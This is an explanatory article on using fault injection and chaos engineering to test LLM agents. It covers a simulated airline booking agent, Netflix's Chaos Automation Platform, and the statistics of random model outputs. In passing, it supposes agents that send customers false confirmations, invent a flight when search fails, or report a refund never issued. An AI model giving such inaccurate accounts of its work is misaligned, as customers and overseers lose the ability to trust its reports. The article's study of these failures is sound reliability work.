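# Fault injection with limited damage as a test of how LLM agents cope when their components fail

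## How agent pipelines work and what a fault-injection experiment is

Fault injection means deliberately making one part of a computer system fail or return wrong content to see how the rest behaves. Large online services use a form of it called chaos engineering, in which engineers break a component for a small share of live traffic and check that the service as a whole keeps working normally.

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly chooses an action, such as looking up a record, and reads the result before choosing the next one. The agent depends on other components, including the tools it calls, the service that runs the model and sometimes other agents, and any of these can fail in the middle of a task. Engineers developed chaos engineering for services built around ordinary code. How much of the method still works for agents is an open question, because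 an LLM can respond to the same input in different ways.

### One booking change, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has a written policy and 13 tools, six of which can change the airline's records. A second language model plays the customer. A typical request is to move a booking to another flight.

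The program first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read, from the airline's policy, a description of each tool and the customer's message. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper that uses a later version of the same airline, lists tools such as `get_reservation_details`, `search_direct_flight` and `update_reservation_flights`. The model cannot access the database directly. It can only produce text that requests a tool call, which the program then carries out.

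*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and the airline agent works the same way. The program sends the prompt to the model service, which returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message. When the user replies, the next prompt contains everything that came before, including old tool results.

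A booking change takes several rounds of this. The policy printed in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) requires the agent to obtain the user id and the reservation id first, so the first model call normally ends in a question to the customer. With the answer in its context, the model requests `get_reservation_details`. The result includes the cabin class, and the policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets. In one of the original benchmark's tasks, the right response is to refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook. If the ticket allows a change, the model requests `search_direct_flight` and reads the list of flights that comes back. Under the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the agent must list the details of any change to the database and get an explicit yes from the customer before making it. The model then requests `update_reservation_flights`, and a last model call turns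 the tool's reply into a confirmation.

That makes six model calls and three tool calls if nothing goes wrong. The first two tool calls only read data. The third has a side effect, a change outside the agent that remains after the conversation ends.

Deployed agents often have more components than this. A retriever finds documents or records and adds them to the model's context, which is useful when the airline's rules are too long to include every time. A memory store keeps notes on the customer between conversations. Agents call many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface. The agent's own protections may not cover these additions. Bolin notes that the sandbox around Codex's built-in shell tool does not cover MCP tools, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

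### Faults, failures and missing warnings

Research on dependable computing distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A component's failure is a fault for the larger system that contains it.

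If the airline's schedule holds a wrong departure time and `search_direct_flight` returns it, the tool has failed. For the agent, the tool's failure is a fault, and the wrong time in the prompt is an error. If the agent moves the customer to that flight and the customer misses it, the agent has failed too. If the customer prefers another flight, the error does no harm. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never cause a failure, so an experiment has to introduce the fault at the component and measure its effect on the service the customer receives.

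They also divide failures by whether a warning comes with them. An announced failure is one the agent can see, such as an error message or a timeout. A silent fault is a well-formed result that is wrong, stale or incomplete and carries no error signal. (The older literature uses "silent failure" for a component that delivers nothing at all.) Iannillo's *ChaosLLM*, a 2025 framework for injecting faults into tool-calling agents, uses four kinds of tool fault, including both announced and silent ones. An unreachable tool rejects the call at once. A slow tool gives the right result late. A tool that hangs never replies, and only a timer in the agent's own program can turn that into an announced failure. An incorrect response arrives promptly and in the right format, but its content is corrupted.

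Every step of the booking change can go wrong with or without a warning:

| Step | Component | Announced failure | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next action | Model service | The service returns an overload error | The model requests a valid call with the wrong reservation id |
| Finding the rules | Retriever | The document search returns an error | The search returns last year's rules on changes |
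| Reading the booking | `get_reservation_details` | The request times out | The tool returns a copy that predates the customer's last change |
| Finding a new flight | `search_direct_flight` | The tool rejects the request | The list omits half of the day's flights |
| Making the change | `update_reservation_flights` | The database refuses the change | The tool reports success and writes nothing |
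| Passing on a refund | Another agent | The other agent does not reply | The other agent reports a refund that it never issued |

Even when an agent receives an error, it may have no way to tell whether the call took effect. A timeout on the update tool means only that no reply arrived in time, and the booking may or may not have changed.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault is brief, like a request that fails while a server restarts. An intermittent fault comes and goes. A permanent fault stays until someone repairs it. The right response depends on the type of fault, because retrying works for transient faults, sometimes works for intermittent ones, and doesn't work for permanent ones. All three may produce the same error message. Experiments do not always cover all three types. In Iannillo's framework, a broken tool stays broken for the whole run, although Iannillo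 expects most production incidents to be transient and notes that transient faults interact with an agent's retries in ways that persistent faults cannot reveal.

### From radiation chambers to Chaos Monkey

Deliberately breaking computers is an old research technique. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) surveys it. Some laboratories attached probes to a chip's pins to alter its electrical currents. A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden put a small two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber and exposed one processor to heavy ions from a radiation source. They compared it with the other processor to detect bits that the radiation had flipped. Other groups used software instead of special hardware to overwrite registers and memory.

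The survey also gives two cautions that apply to agents. First, injection software can disturb the system it is meant to test. A null injection, in which the software runs but changes nothing, can measure that disturbance. Second, injection shows how a system responds to a fault but not how often the fault occurs, so it cannot produce figures such as the mean time between failures.

Netflix began injecting faults into its live systems when it moved from its own data centres to machines rented from Amazon, where it expected individual machines to fail more often. Its *5 Lessons We've Learned Using AWS* (December 2010) described Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers and services at random. Netflix reasoned that a company cannot count on surviving a real outage unless it constantly tests its ability to survive failures. Netflix (2011) compared this to puncturing one's own tyre in the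 driveway on a Sunday afternoon to practise changing it. Engineers ran Chaos Monkey in the middle of the business day and stood by to deal with whatever broke.

The 2011 post introduced more "monkeys", including Latency Monkey, which delays the replies that services send each other, and Chaos Gorilla, which simulates the loss of an entire Amazon availability zone, a group of machines that is meant to fail independently of the others. Much of this was still an aspiration, according to the post, and Hochstein (2018), in *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix*, recalled finding only Chaos Monkey in use on joining the company. Ariel Tseitlin, then Netflix's director of cloud solutions, argued in ACM Queue in 2013 that delays deserved their own tool because a server that still works, but slowly or with occasional errors, is harder to detect and survive than a dead one, which is fairly easy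 to replace with a healthy server.

Random breakage became an experimental method in the following years. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, wrote that the Netflix team had come to see its exercises as more than breaking things in production, that is, while the system serves real users. They set out hypotheses, variables and comparison groups, as in other experimental fields. The web page *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, last updated in March 2019, is the standard short statement of the field, which it defines as experimenting on a system to build confidence that the system can withstand turbulent conditions in production. The Netflix article has four principles: build a hypothesis around steady state, vary real-world events, experiment in production, and automate the experiments. The updated page adds a fifth, to keep the damage small.

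The method has since spread to other fields. *Chaos Engineering of Ethereum Blockchain Clients* (2021) applies it to the software that runs a cryptocurrency network. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) is an early proposal to use it on groups of cooperating LLM agents. The paper is the plan for a doctoral project due to finish in December 2028 and contains no results on agents yet.

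### The steps of a chaos experiment

A chaos experiment injects faults into a system and compares the results with an untouched control, to test a stated hypothesis that the system stays healthy. It begins by defining the steady state, the measured range of outputs that counts as normal service. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on chaos engineering in software delivery, found that the steady state and the hypothesis are among the concepts its sources mention most. Netflix's main measure is the number of viewers who start a video each second. This number varies slowly and predictably over the day, so engineers can recognise an unusual dip. Basiri and colleagues prefer it to internal measures such as processor load because it directly shows whether customers get what they came for.

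A comparable measure for the airline agent would be the share of requested changes that end with the right booking in the database. Yao and colleagues could compute this exactly because they wrote each task to have only one correct final database state. However, an agent that reached this state could pass even if it had broken the policy by not asking for the customer's confirmation.

The hypothesis is that the steady state will continue despite the fault. It should be specific enough for the experiment to disprove. For the airline, the hypothesis might be that if one flight search in ten returns an error, the share of correct bookings will stay within its normal range and no customer will receive a false confirmation.

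The next step is to choose the groups to compare. Basiri and colleagues use Netflix's bookmark service, which stores the point where a viewer stopped watching, as an example. They take a small percentage of users and divide it into a control group and an experimental group. A surge of traffic or a new software release during the experiment should then affect both groups, so a difference between them suggests that the fault had an effect.

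The engineers then inject the fault. In the bookmark example, every request to the service fails for the experimental group and succeeds for the control group. The faults should resemble real events, such as crashed servers or malformed replies. With an agent, the injector can sit between the model and the tool. Iannillo wraps the program's call to the tool in a thin layer of code that can raise an error, delay the reply or alter it. The wrapper does not change the agent's prompts or the tool.

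After some time, the engineers compare the steady state in the two groups. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* describes this as an attempt to disprove the hypothesis. A clear difference reveals a weakness they can repair before it affects everyone. If they find no difference, they gain confidence in the system, especially if the fault was severe.

The design also covers when to stop an experiment, which is after a planned period or sooner if something looks wrong. The Netflix engineers may end one early when internal measures show a malfunction, even if viewers have noticed nothing. Tseitlin writes in ACM Queue that automated injection has to stop during any real incident, because it would weaken a system that is already unhealthy.

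An experiment's blast radius is which users, tasks and records it can harm while it runs, and how badly. Restricting the fault to a few users reduces the number of people at risk but not how much each of them can lose, which depends on what the system does when the component is missing.

Engineers hope for graceful degradation, which means that a system loses some function in a controlled way when a component fails. If the bookmark service fails, Netflix can start the video from the beginning. If the recommendation service fails, it shows popular titles instead of personal picks. Viewers can see the substitution, so Netflix has little need to explain it. An airline customer usually cannot see the database, so for an agent the term must also include safe behaviour and a truthful report of what was not done. An agent without a working flight search degrades gracefully if it leaves the booking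 untouched, says that it could not search and offers a transfer to a human, rather than inventing a flight.

### What the method assumes

These steps rest on assumptions that ordinary online services meet fairly well. Health has to be measurable, and Basiri and colleagues say they rely on complex systems behaving regularly enough to be predictable. An agent might meet these assumptions less well because it can close every conversation promptly and politely even when it books the wrong flights.

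The two groups also have to be alike in everything but the fault. A language model's choice of words can vary by chance, so an agent may handle two identical requests differently, and the groups may differ even without a fault.

The engineers must be able to remove the fault. At Netflix, they switch off the injector and the next bookmark request succeeds. But in the loop that Bolin describes, a tool result stays in the prompt, so a false departure time can influence later model calls long after the tool works again.

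Finally, the damage must have a limit that the engineers know in advance. A viewer without a bookmark loses a minute finding the right scene, but an agent that acts on a false result may use any of its tools, including the one that cancels reservations.

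## How Netflix runs fault experiments on live traffic

Netflix automated the steps of a chaos experiment with a program called the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP). *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version that a few teams were trying out. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes its successor, which a team of one to four engineers had built in about three years. The two papers are the best public record of how a company injects faults into a service while customers are using it.

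ChAP tests whether Netflix can really do without the services it treats as optional. For each call to such a service, engineers write a fallback, a default response for when the call fails. Fallbacks run much less often than the normal code, so a mistake in one can go unnoticed until a real outage. The 2017 paper gives an example of how a bad fallback could make a failure worse. Service A normally calls B, which calls C. C becomes overloaded and returns errors, B's fallback doesn't work, and B starts returning errors too. A then falls back to calling C directly, which adds to C's load and causes an outage.

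### One experiment, step by step

In the 2019 paper, Basiri and colleagues return to the bookmark service and show how ChAP tests whether people can still start videos without it. A larger service called API, which runs on 180 servers in the example, calls the bookmark service.

ChAP first makes two small copies of the API cluster, a baseline and a canary, with the same software and settings as the original. The terms come from software releases, where a canary is a small group of servers that runs the new code before the rest. Each copy has two servers, about 1% of the original. The baseline is as new and as small as the canary, so neither age nor size can explain a difference between them.

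ChAP then starts a monitoring job that counts successful and failed video starts in both groups and reports once a second. Engineers typically can't query Netflix's ordinary measurements reliably until they are five minutes old, which is too slow if an experiment is stopping people from watching.

Every request from a viewer's device enters through a gateway. The gateway randomly assigns 1% of active users to the baseline group and another 1% to the canary group. It attaches instructions to each of their requests, and these travel with the request from one service to the next. The instructions send baseline users' requests to the baseline cluster and canary users' requests to the canary cluster. For canary users, they also make every call to the bookmark service return an error. The bookmark service itself keeps running, and everyone else's bookmarks still work.

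The main measurement is the rate of video starts, which Netflix calls stream starts per second (SPS). ChAP collects it from the servers and viewers' devices. It also compares the health of the two clusters, including their response times, error rates and processor load.

When the time is up, ChAP removes the instructions, deletes both clusters and passes the measurements to Kayenta, the statistical program Netflix uses to compare new software releases with old ones. Kayenta looks for significant differences between the groups. In the 2017 version, an engineer had to judge the graphs by eye.

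ChAP could inject only errors and delays. Basiri and colleagues argue that these cover a lot, because a bad software release often looks like errors to the calling program, and a server short of memory looks slow. They do not cover every failure, however. In one experiment, the system coped well when a service returned errors, but Netflix still had an incident when none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them. Neither kind of fault is silent, so the papers contain no test of a service that returns wrong data.

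### Why users stay in their group

ChAP originally split traffic by request instead of by user. Basiri's 2016 slides, *Automating Chaos Experiments In Production*, show 1% of requests going to each group, and the example in the 2017 paper uses 0.15%. Splitting by request creates a problem when a device retries a failed request. If ChAP assigns each request separately and 1% go to the experimental group, the retry has a 99% chance of avoiding the fault. The viewer is then unaffected, but the experiment may miss a weakness that would matter in a real outage.

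Haley Tucker explained in *A Sticky Situation*, a 2021 talk about ChAP, that Netflix's ordinary release canaries put viewers at relatively low risk but can hide some errors. ChAP now keeps each user in one group for the whole experiment, so a retry hits the same fault, as it would if the service were down for everyone.

Keeping each customer in one group also helps to find faults that only cause trouble at a later step. To play a video, a device first fetches a manifest, which describes the available streams, and then a licence. Tucker described a test of a new manifest service that returned one list in a different order from the old service. The manifest request succeeded, but the licence request failed. ChAP stopped that experiment after about a minute. An agent's tool calls depend on each other in a similar way, so an experiment on the airline agent would have to keep each customer in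 the same group for at least a whole conversation.

Hochstein called this "stickiness" the big idea behind ChAP and applied it to servers as well as users. Some problems appear only when many calls fail together, so ChAP sends the canary users' requests to two dedicated servers that handle no other requests. A shortage of memory or processing capacity then shows up much as it would in a full outage. If ChAP spread the canary users over all 180 API servers, only about one request in a hundred on each server would come from them.

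The drawback is a higher risk to the people in the canary group, who meet the fault on every attempt until the experiment ends.

### The safeguards

The 2019 paper lists four safeguards:

- **Running hours.** Experiments run only on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., when engineers are likely to be at work.
- **Total traffic.** All the experiments running at one time can affect at most 5% of traffic in any of Netflix's three server regions. At 1% of users per group, that leaves room for only a handful.
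- **Failover.** ChAP does not run experiments while Netflix is moving traffic out of a region that has a problem.
- **Automatic stop.** ChAP ends an experiment early if it detects too much harm to customers. The test is cruder than Kayenta's final analysis.

Netflix added automatic stopping after the first version, and Basiri listed it as future work in 2016. Nora Jones, another member of the team, recalled in LaunchDarkly's *Testing in Production the Netflix Way* that engineers used to start a failure experiment, hope it went well and watch the graphs together in a war room. Hochstein said in 2018 that the system took under five minutes to stop an experiment automatically, and Tucker said in 2021 that it took two to three minutes. According to Jones, customers mostly experience a stopped experiment as a blip.

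Netflix engineers have described further safeguards in talks. Tucker's slides for QCon New York's *Unbreakable* (2018) show groups of 0.5% of traffic, a kill switch, a pause over the holidays and a queue that limits how many experiments run at once. ChAP also shuts down if the control group has too many errors, if the injection code produces unrelated errors or if part of the platform crashes. On Gremlin's podcast *Break Things on Purpose*, Tucker added that anyone in the company can stop all experiments with one button, so nobody has to argue during an outage about whether an experiment caused it. If a failover begins, ChAP stops the experiments in progress and holds back the queue. Engineers can try a fault on a single device before trying it on a group of users. Jones told the LaunchDarkly audience that a failed experiment cannot run again automatically until someone marks the problem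 as resolved.

Another safeguard is the choice of experiments. Few teams set up their own, so Netflix built a service called Monocle to generate them. Monocle excludes a failure experiment if the call has no fallback, if its data on the call is out of date, or if an engineer has recorded that a failure would affect video starts, downloads, logins or signups. It ranks the rest with a score:

*score = type of call × share of requests × (1 + retries) × linked calls × safety × type of experiment*

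An experiment's score is the product of several factors. The type of call contributes 100 if the code has a wrapper from Hystrix, Netflix's library for timeouts and fallbacks, and 1 if it is a bare network call. The share of requests that trigger the call contributes 0, 10, 100 or 1,000. An outright failure contributes 3, and the two kinds of delay contribute 2 and 1. Safety is +1, or −1 if Monocle considers the experiment unsafe, in which case the score is negative and the experiment never runs. For example, a safe failure experiment on a wrapped call that 5% of requests trigger, with one retry and one linked network call, scores 100 × 100 × 2 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 60,000.

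These rules make the experiments safer but limit what they can find, because Monocle mainly tests failures that engineers already expect to be harmless.

### What the experiments found

The 2019 paper summarizes the results of Monocle's experiments in one sentence. They revealed several badly set timeouts and some services that mattered more to the business than their owners had intended. In a 2019 review with the same title as the paper, Adrian Colyer wished for more detail on how much the work had improved Netflix's resilience. According to Tucker's slides for QCon New York, one round of automated experiments found 14 vulnerabilities and caused no outages. The slides do not give the number of experiments, so it is unclear how common such weaknesses were.

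The best-explained finding comes from an experiment, described by Basiri and colleagues, that added about 900 milliseconds to one type of call. Hystrix gives each type of wrapped call a pool of ten threads by default, and each thread handles one call at a time, so with the delay the pool could finish only about eleven calls a second. Once all the threads were busy, Hystrix rejected further calls and served the fallback, then stopped trying the real service for a while. The timeout was much longer than almost any normal call took, so slow calls blocked the threads for longer than necessary. The engineers fixed this by shortening the timeout.

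Other experiments confirmed or explained problems that engineers could not easily test elsewhere. In an account for LaunchDarkly, Jones described one that found a broken fallback before it caused an incident. The service's owner had thought the service was non-critical. In another, engineers added 500 milliseconds of delay to reproduce a signup problem that appeared intermittently at night. Ordinary tests can miss such weaknesses. In a QCon New York interview about *UNBREAKABLE*, Tucker mentioned a supposedly non-critical service that caused a customer outage when it failed, even though it had many unit and integration tests.

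### False alarms and noisy counts

Some apparent weaknesses were false alarms. Basiri and colleagues worried that these would make service teams lose confidence in the results, so a member of Basiri's team checked each apparent weakness by hand before reporting it. They found this slow and tedious, and Colyer thought it looked like the bottleneck of the whole process. Neither ChAP paper gives a false-alarm rate.

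Even a real weakness could be hard to trace. Tucker told Gremlin that a fault might be three layers down while the error appeared on a viewer's television, because every service in between had passed on a fallback that the television could not handle. Netflix had been turning the automatic experiments on and off because the analysis did not keep up with the problems they found.

Hochstein described the size of an experiment as a compromise. Too much fault injection harms customers unnecessarily, while too little makes it impossible to tell whether there is a weakness. The length of each experiment, the amount of traffic and the thresholds for automatic stopping all needed a lot of tuning.

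Error counts were especially difficult because errors are much rarer than successful starts, so the two groups are more likely to differ by chance. A single faulty device can also report the same error repeatedly. If that device lands in the canary group, the injected fault appears to be hurting many people. The engineers had to raise the error threshold for automatic stops substantially, so a real increase in errors has to be larger before ChAP reacts. Colyer suggested counting errors per device instead. Tucker later described a case in which devices retried and reported every attempt, so each lost video start produced about four errors.

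Successful starts have the opposite weakness, because total SPS barely changes if a fault stops all playback on one rare brand of television. Netflix could put more of those televisions into the experiment, but Basiri and colleagues were reluctant to do so because the owners of those sets would bear more of the risk.

The injection code can fail too. Hochstein showed an error log from a bug in Netflix's fault-injection library, which was part of every application, and warned that safety features add complexity. A null injection would help catch this kind of bug before experimenters attribute it to the component under test.

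### Netflix's work since 2019

Netflix has kept using ChAP and extended it beyond chaos experiments. By 2021 Tucker had described it as a general platform for comparing a changed system with an unchanged one, including tests of new software and data. AWS's *The Evolution of Chaos Engineering at Netflix* (2022) called the wider practice "infrastructure experimentation". InfoQ's *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding* (2025) reported that Netflix uses ChAP before major releases to check that overloaded services reject their least important requests first.

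*The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026), the newest account, describes how Netflix tests for wrong data, which the 2019 version of ChAP could not inject. In one incident, a manual repair accidentally emptied a data feed for some titles in Netflix's catalogue, and viewers could not play videos. The company's release canaries missed the problem because no code had changed. Netflix now tests each new version of the catalogue on a canary cluster with real viewers, and keeps a baseline cluster on the current version. The check takes less than ten minutes. Replaying copies of old requests to the catalogue service was not enough, because it could not reproduce everything else that happens when someone plays a video.

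To test the check, the engineers deliberately corrupted the catalogue, for example by blocking high-profile titles, and sent about 0.2% of global traffic through the experiment. It detected the problems in 2.5 to 4 minutes and blocked the bad version. Amados found SPS more reliable than error rates here because a service can return bad data without reporting an error. This is good evidence that live experiments can detect some silent faults, but these faults were severe enough to stop people from watching. A wrong film description could pass the same check because viewers would still press play.

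### Why the method suits Netflix

Netflix handles so many short, similar requests that it can put 1% of its users in each group and still count video starts every second. Tucker advises against these experiments on services with little traffic, where the platform cannot determine whether to stop and may keep exposing users to the fault. An airline agent that handles 5,000 conversations a day would have only 50 a day in each 1% group, all somewhat different.

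Success is also quick and easy to measure, because the viewer's device reports whether the video starts. In 2021 Netflix was not running these experiments on its signup services because it did not monitor signups well enough. An agent's mistake can take much longer to appear. For example, a customer whose agent booked a flight for the wrong day may find out only at the airport.

Engineers also decide in advance what should happen when a component fails, and write that fallback into the code. Monocle can look up whether a call has a fallback and whether it has worked recently. In the 2017 version, ChAP counted successful and failed fallbacks separately, so an engineer could see whether the fallback code had worked. By contrast, when a tool fails during an agent's task, the model may choose what to do at that moment.

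Finally, most failures that Netflix injects do little harm, like the lost bookmarks, and stop when the experiment ends. Netflix is more careful with requests that change data. Mendiratta and Fedorka explain in *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix* that Netflix's database gateway prioritizes writes over reads during an overload, because a failed write loses data, while a failed read can usually be retried.

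At Netflix, the effects of an error can continue after the error itself has ended. Basiri and colleagues' earlier article on chaos engineering describes a service that briefly returned an error, which a cache stored by mistake. Other programs that made the same request then received the stored error. Engineers can clear a cache, but if an agent gives up a seat by mistake, the seat may be gone by the time anyone notices.

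## What repeated runs can and cannot show when the model is random

In a chaos experiment on an LLM agent, a difference between the two groups may come from the fault or from the model's own randomness. An experiment can separate the two causes, but it may need far more runs than a small blast radius allows.

### Why identical runs end differently

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

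In practice it often doesn't, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He (September 2025), explains why. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A model service handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the service is, affects that order. Other users' traffic can therefore shift the probabilities slightly, which can change which token is most likely when two are almost equal.

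Thinking Machines sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team made the model add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't make that change. The number and version of the chips also affect the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

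A different name for the same city does no harm in a short answer, but an agent reads its own earlier output before every step, so small differences can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one agent at temperature zero on the same programming task. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

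### How much agents vary

Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, temperature and agent program, running each one ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap in success rate between the best and worst runs for each combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reliably reduce the gap.

Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than the overall success rate does, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

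Some newer models are steadier. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, success rates over three complete reruns had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same result three times on 93% of database tasks, compared with 78–79% for DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o. Three reruns give only a rough estimate, though. In a larger comparison, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models released up to mid-2026 five times on each task. None was very consistent in whether it succeeded, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

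Some of those tasks came from τ-bench's simulated airline. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. Such errors would also distort a steady state based on the share of correct bookings.

Variation between runs can be concentrated in a few tasks. In *ContractBench* (2026), eight of the 33 tasks account for most of it, and the rest almost always end the same way. Those eight tasks have tight time limits or limits on how often the agent may call a tool. Injected delays and errors create similar pressure, so runs with faults may vary more than control runs.

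With only a few runs of each, a comparison can even rank two agents in the wrong order. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave one machine-learning task to six pairings of agent and model, 52 times each. Results varied more between identical runs of a typical pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. In comparisons based on three runs per pairing, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliable comparisons would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs per pairing. They used hosted models and point out that a provider can change the software, load and routing behind a model at any time. This is another reason to run the two groups of a chaos experiment at the same time.

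*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from which questions are in the sample, since some are harder than others. The variances of the two add up to the total variance.

In live traffic, each request normally runs once, so an experiment measures both kinds of variation together. If each outcome is either success or failure and the average success rate is *p*, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*). At 80% success this is 0.16, whether every request has an 80% chance of succeeding or 80% of requests always succeed and the other 20% always fail. Testing an ordinary program that fails on 20% of its requests would therefore take just as many customers, so the model's randomness doesn't by itself increase the number a live experiment needs.

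### A hypothesis with a margin

Two healthy groups will rarely have exactly the same success rate, so the hypothesis has to allow for some difference. Instead of "the steady state will continue", it can say "the fault lowers the success rate by less than five percentage points". The five points are the margin, which engineers should choose before the experiment according to how much harm they would accept. *Superiority and non-inferiority*, an article on medical trials, argues for the smallest difference that would matter to doctors and patients. For the airline, that might be the number of extra failed booking changes it would tolerate during a real outage. (Rabanser and colleagues instead divide the success rate with faults by the rate without them, so a fall from 80% to 75% becomes 0.94.)

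An ordinary significance test cannot establish this hypothesis, because it assumes that there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. As *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), a comparison of AI agents with human software analysts, puts it, "A difference test cannot show that two groups are the same."

Suppose the airline's agent succeeds in 40 of 50 conversations without a fault and 36 of 50 with one. This drop of eight percentage points is not statistically significant, because chance alone would often produce a gap that large. But the data are also compatible with a true drop of up to about 22 points, the one-sided 95% confidence limit. If the engineers concluded from the lack of a significant difference that the agent tolerates the fault, they could miss a serious weakness. They would also have an incentive to run small experiments, which are the least likely to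 find a significant difference.

Researchers who inject faults into agents sometimes treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that there is no difference. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) compared a null injection with no injector at all. None of their 18 tests was significant, and they concluded that the injector did not interfere, although they allow that it may have slightly affected one of their six agents. They had also corrected for the number of tests, which guards against false alarms by making differences harder to find, and so makes it easier to conclude that there are none.

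Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test to show that a new treatment is worse than an old one by less than a chosen margin, if it is worse at all. The test starts from the assumption that the treatment is worse by at least the margin, and the data have to rule this out. According to *Through the looking glass*, the treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval, the range of true differences compatible with the data, excludes losses as large as the margin. In the airline example, the interval extends to a drop of 22 points, so the agent does not pass with a five-point margin.

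*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether an agent has become worse, uses three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. A chaos experiment could use the same ones. The agent passes if every drop in the interval is smaller than the margin, and fails if every drop is at least as large as the margin. If the interval contains both, the result is inconclusive and the engineers need more runs.

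A margin on the success rate does not rule out rare, serious harm. The airline also originally hypothesized that no customer would receive a false confirmation, and no number of runs can prove that. If none of *n* independent runs produces one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the 95% upper confidence limit). That limit is 6% after 50 clean runs and about 0.4% after 790. At a rate of 0.4%, a small airline with 1,000 daily requests would still send four false confirmations a day if the fault affected every request.

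### How many runs a margin needs

The required number of runs in each group is approximately:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*m* − *D*)²

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the true success rates without and with the fault, *D* is the drop from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and *m* is the margin. The value *z*₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, so an agent whose true drop equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing. The value *z*₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, which is an 80% chance that an agent whose true drop is *D* passes. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives a version of this formula for medical trials.

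For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, a margin of five percentage points and a fault that actually does no harm, the first factor is (1.645 + 0.842)², or about 6.18, and the second is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Dividing their product by 0.05² gives about 790 runs per group. The formula is approximate. For a 90% success rate it gives 445 runs, while the statistical program *artbin*, which uses a more careful method, gives 457.

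If the agent handles 1,000 requests a day and the experiment puts 1% in each group, each group gets ten runs a day:

| Margin | Runs per group | Days with 1% in each group | Days with 5% in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 4,950 | 495 | 99 |
| 5 points | about 790 | 79 | 16 |
| 10 points | about 200 | 20 | 4 |
| 20 points | about 50 | 5 | 1 |

These figures assume that the fault does no harm, which is optimistic. If it lowers the success rate by two points, the agent is still within the five-point margin, but distinguishing a two-point drop from a five-point drop takes about 2,280 runs per group, or 228 days.

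A more reliable agent needs fewer runs to test at a given margin, because outcomes vary most when success and failure are equally likely. At 95% success, a five-point margin needs only about 235 runs per group. But a five-point drop would double that agent's failures, from 5% to 10%, while at 80% success it would increase failures by a quarter. Engineers may therefore want a smaller margin for a better agent, and the extra runs this requires would cancel the reduction.

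The table shows the conflict between a small blast radius and an informative test. With 1% of traffic in each group, the airline can rule out a disaster within a week, but it needs 79 days to rule out a five-point drop. In that time, the airline will probably change the agent's prompt, tools or model, so the result would describe a mixture of several agents.

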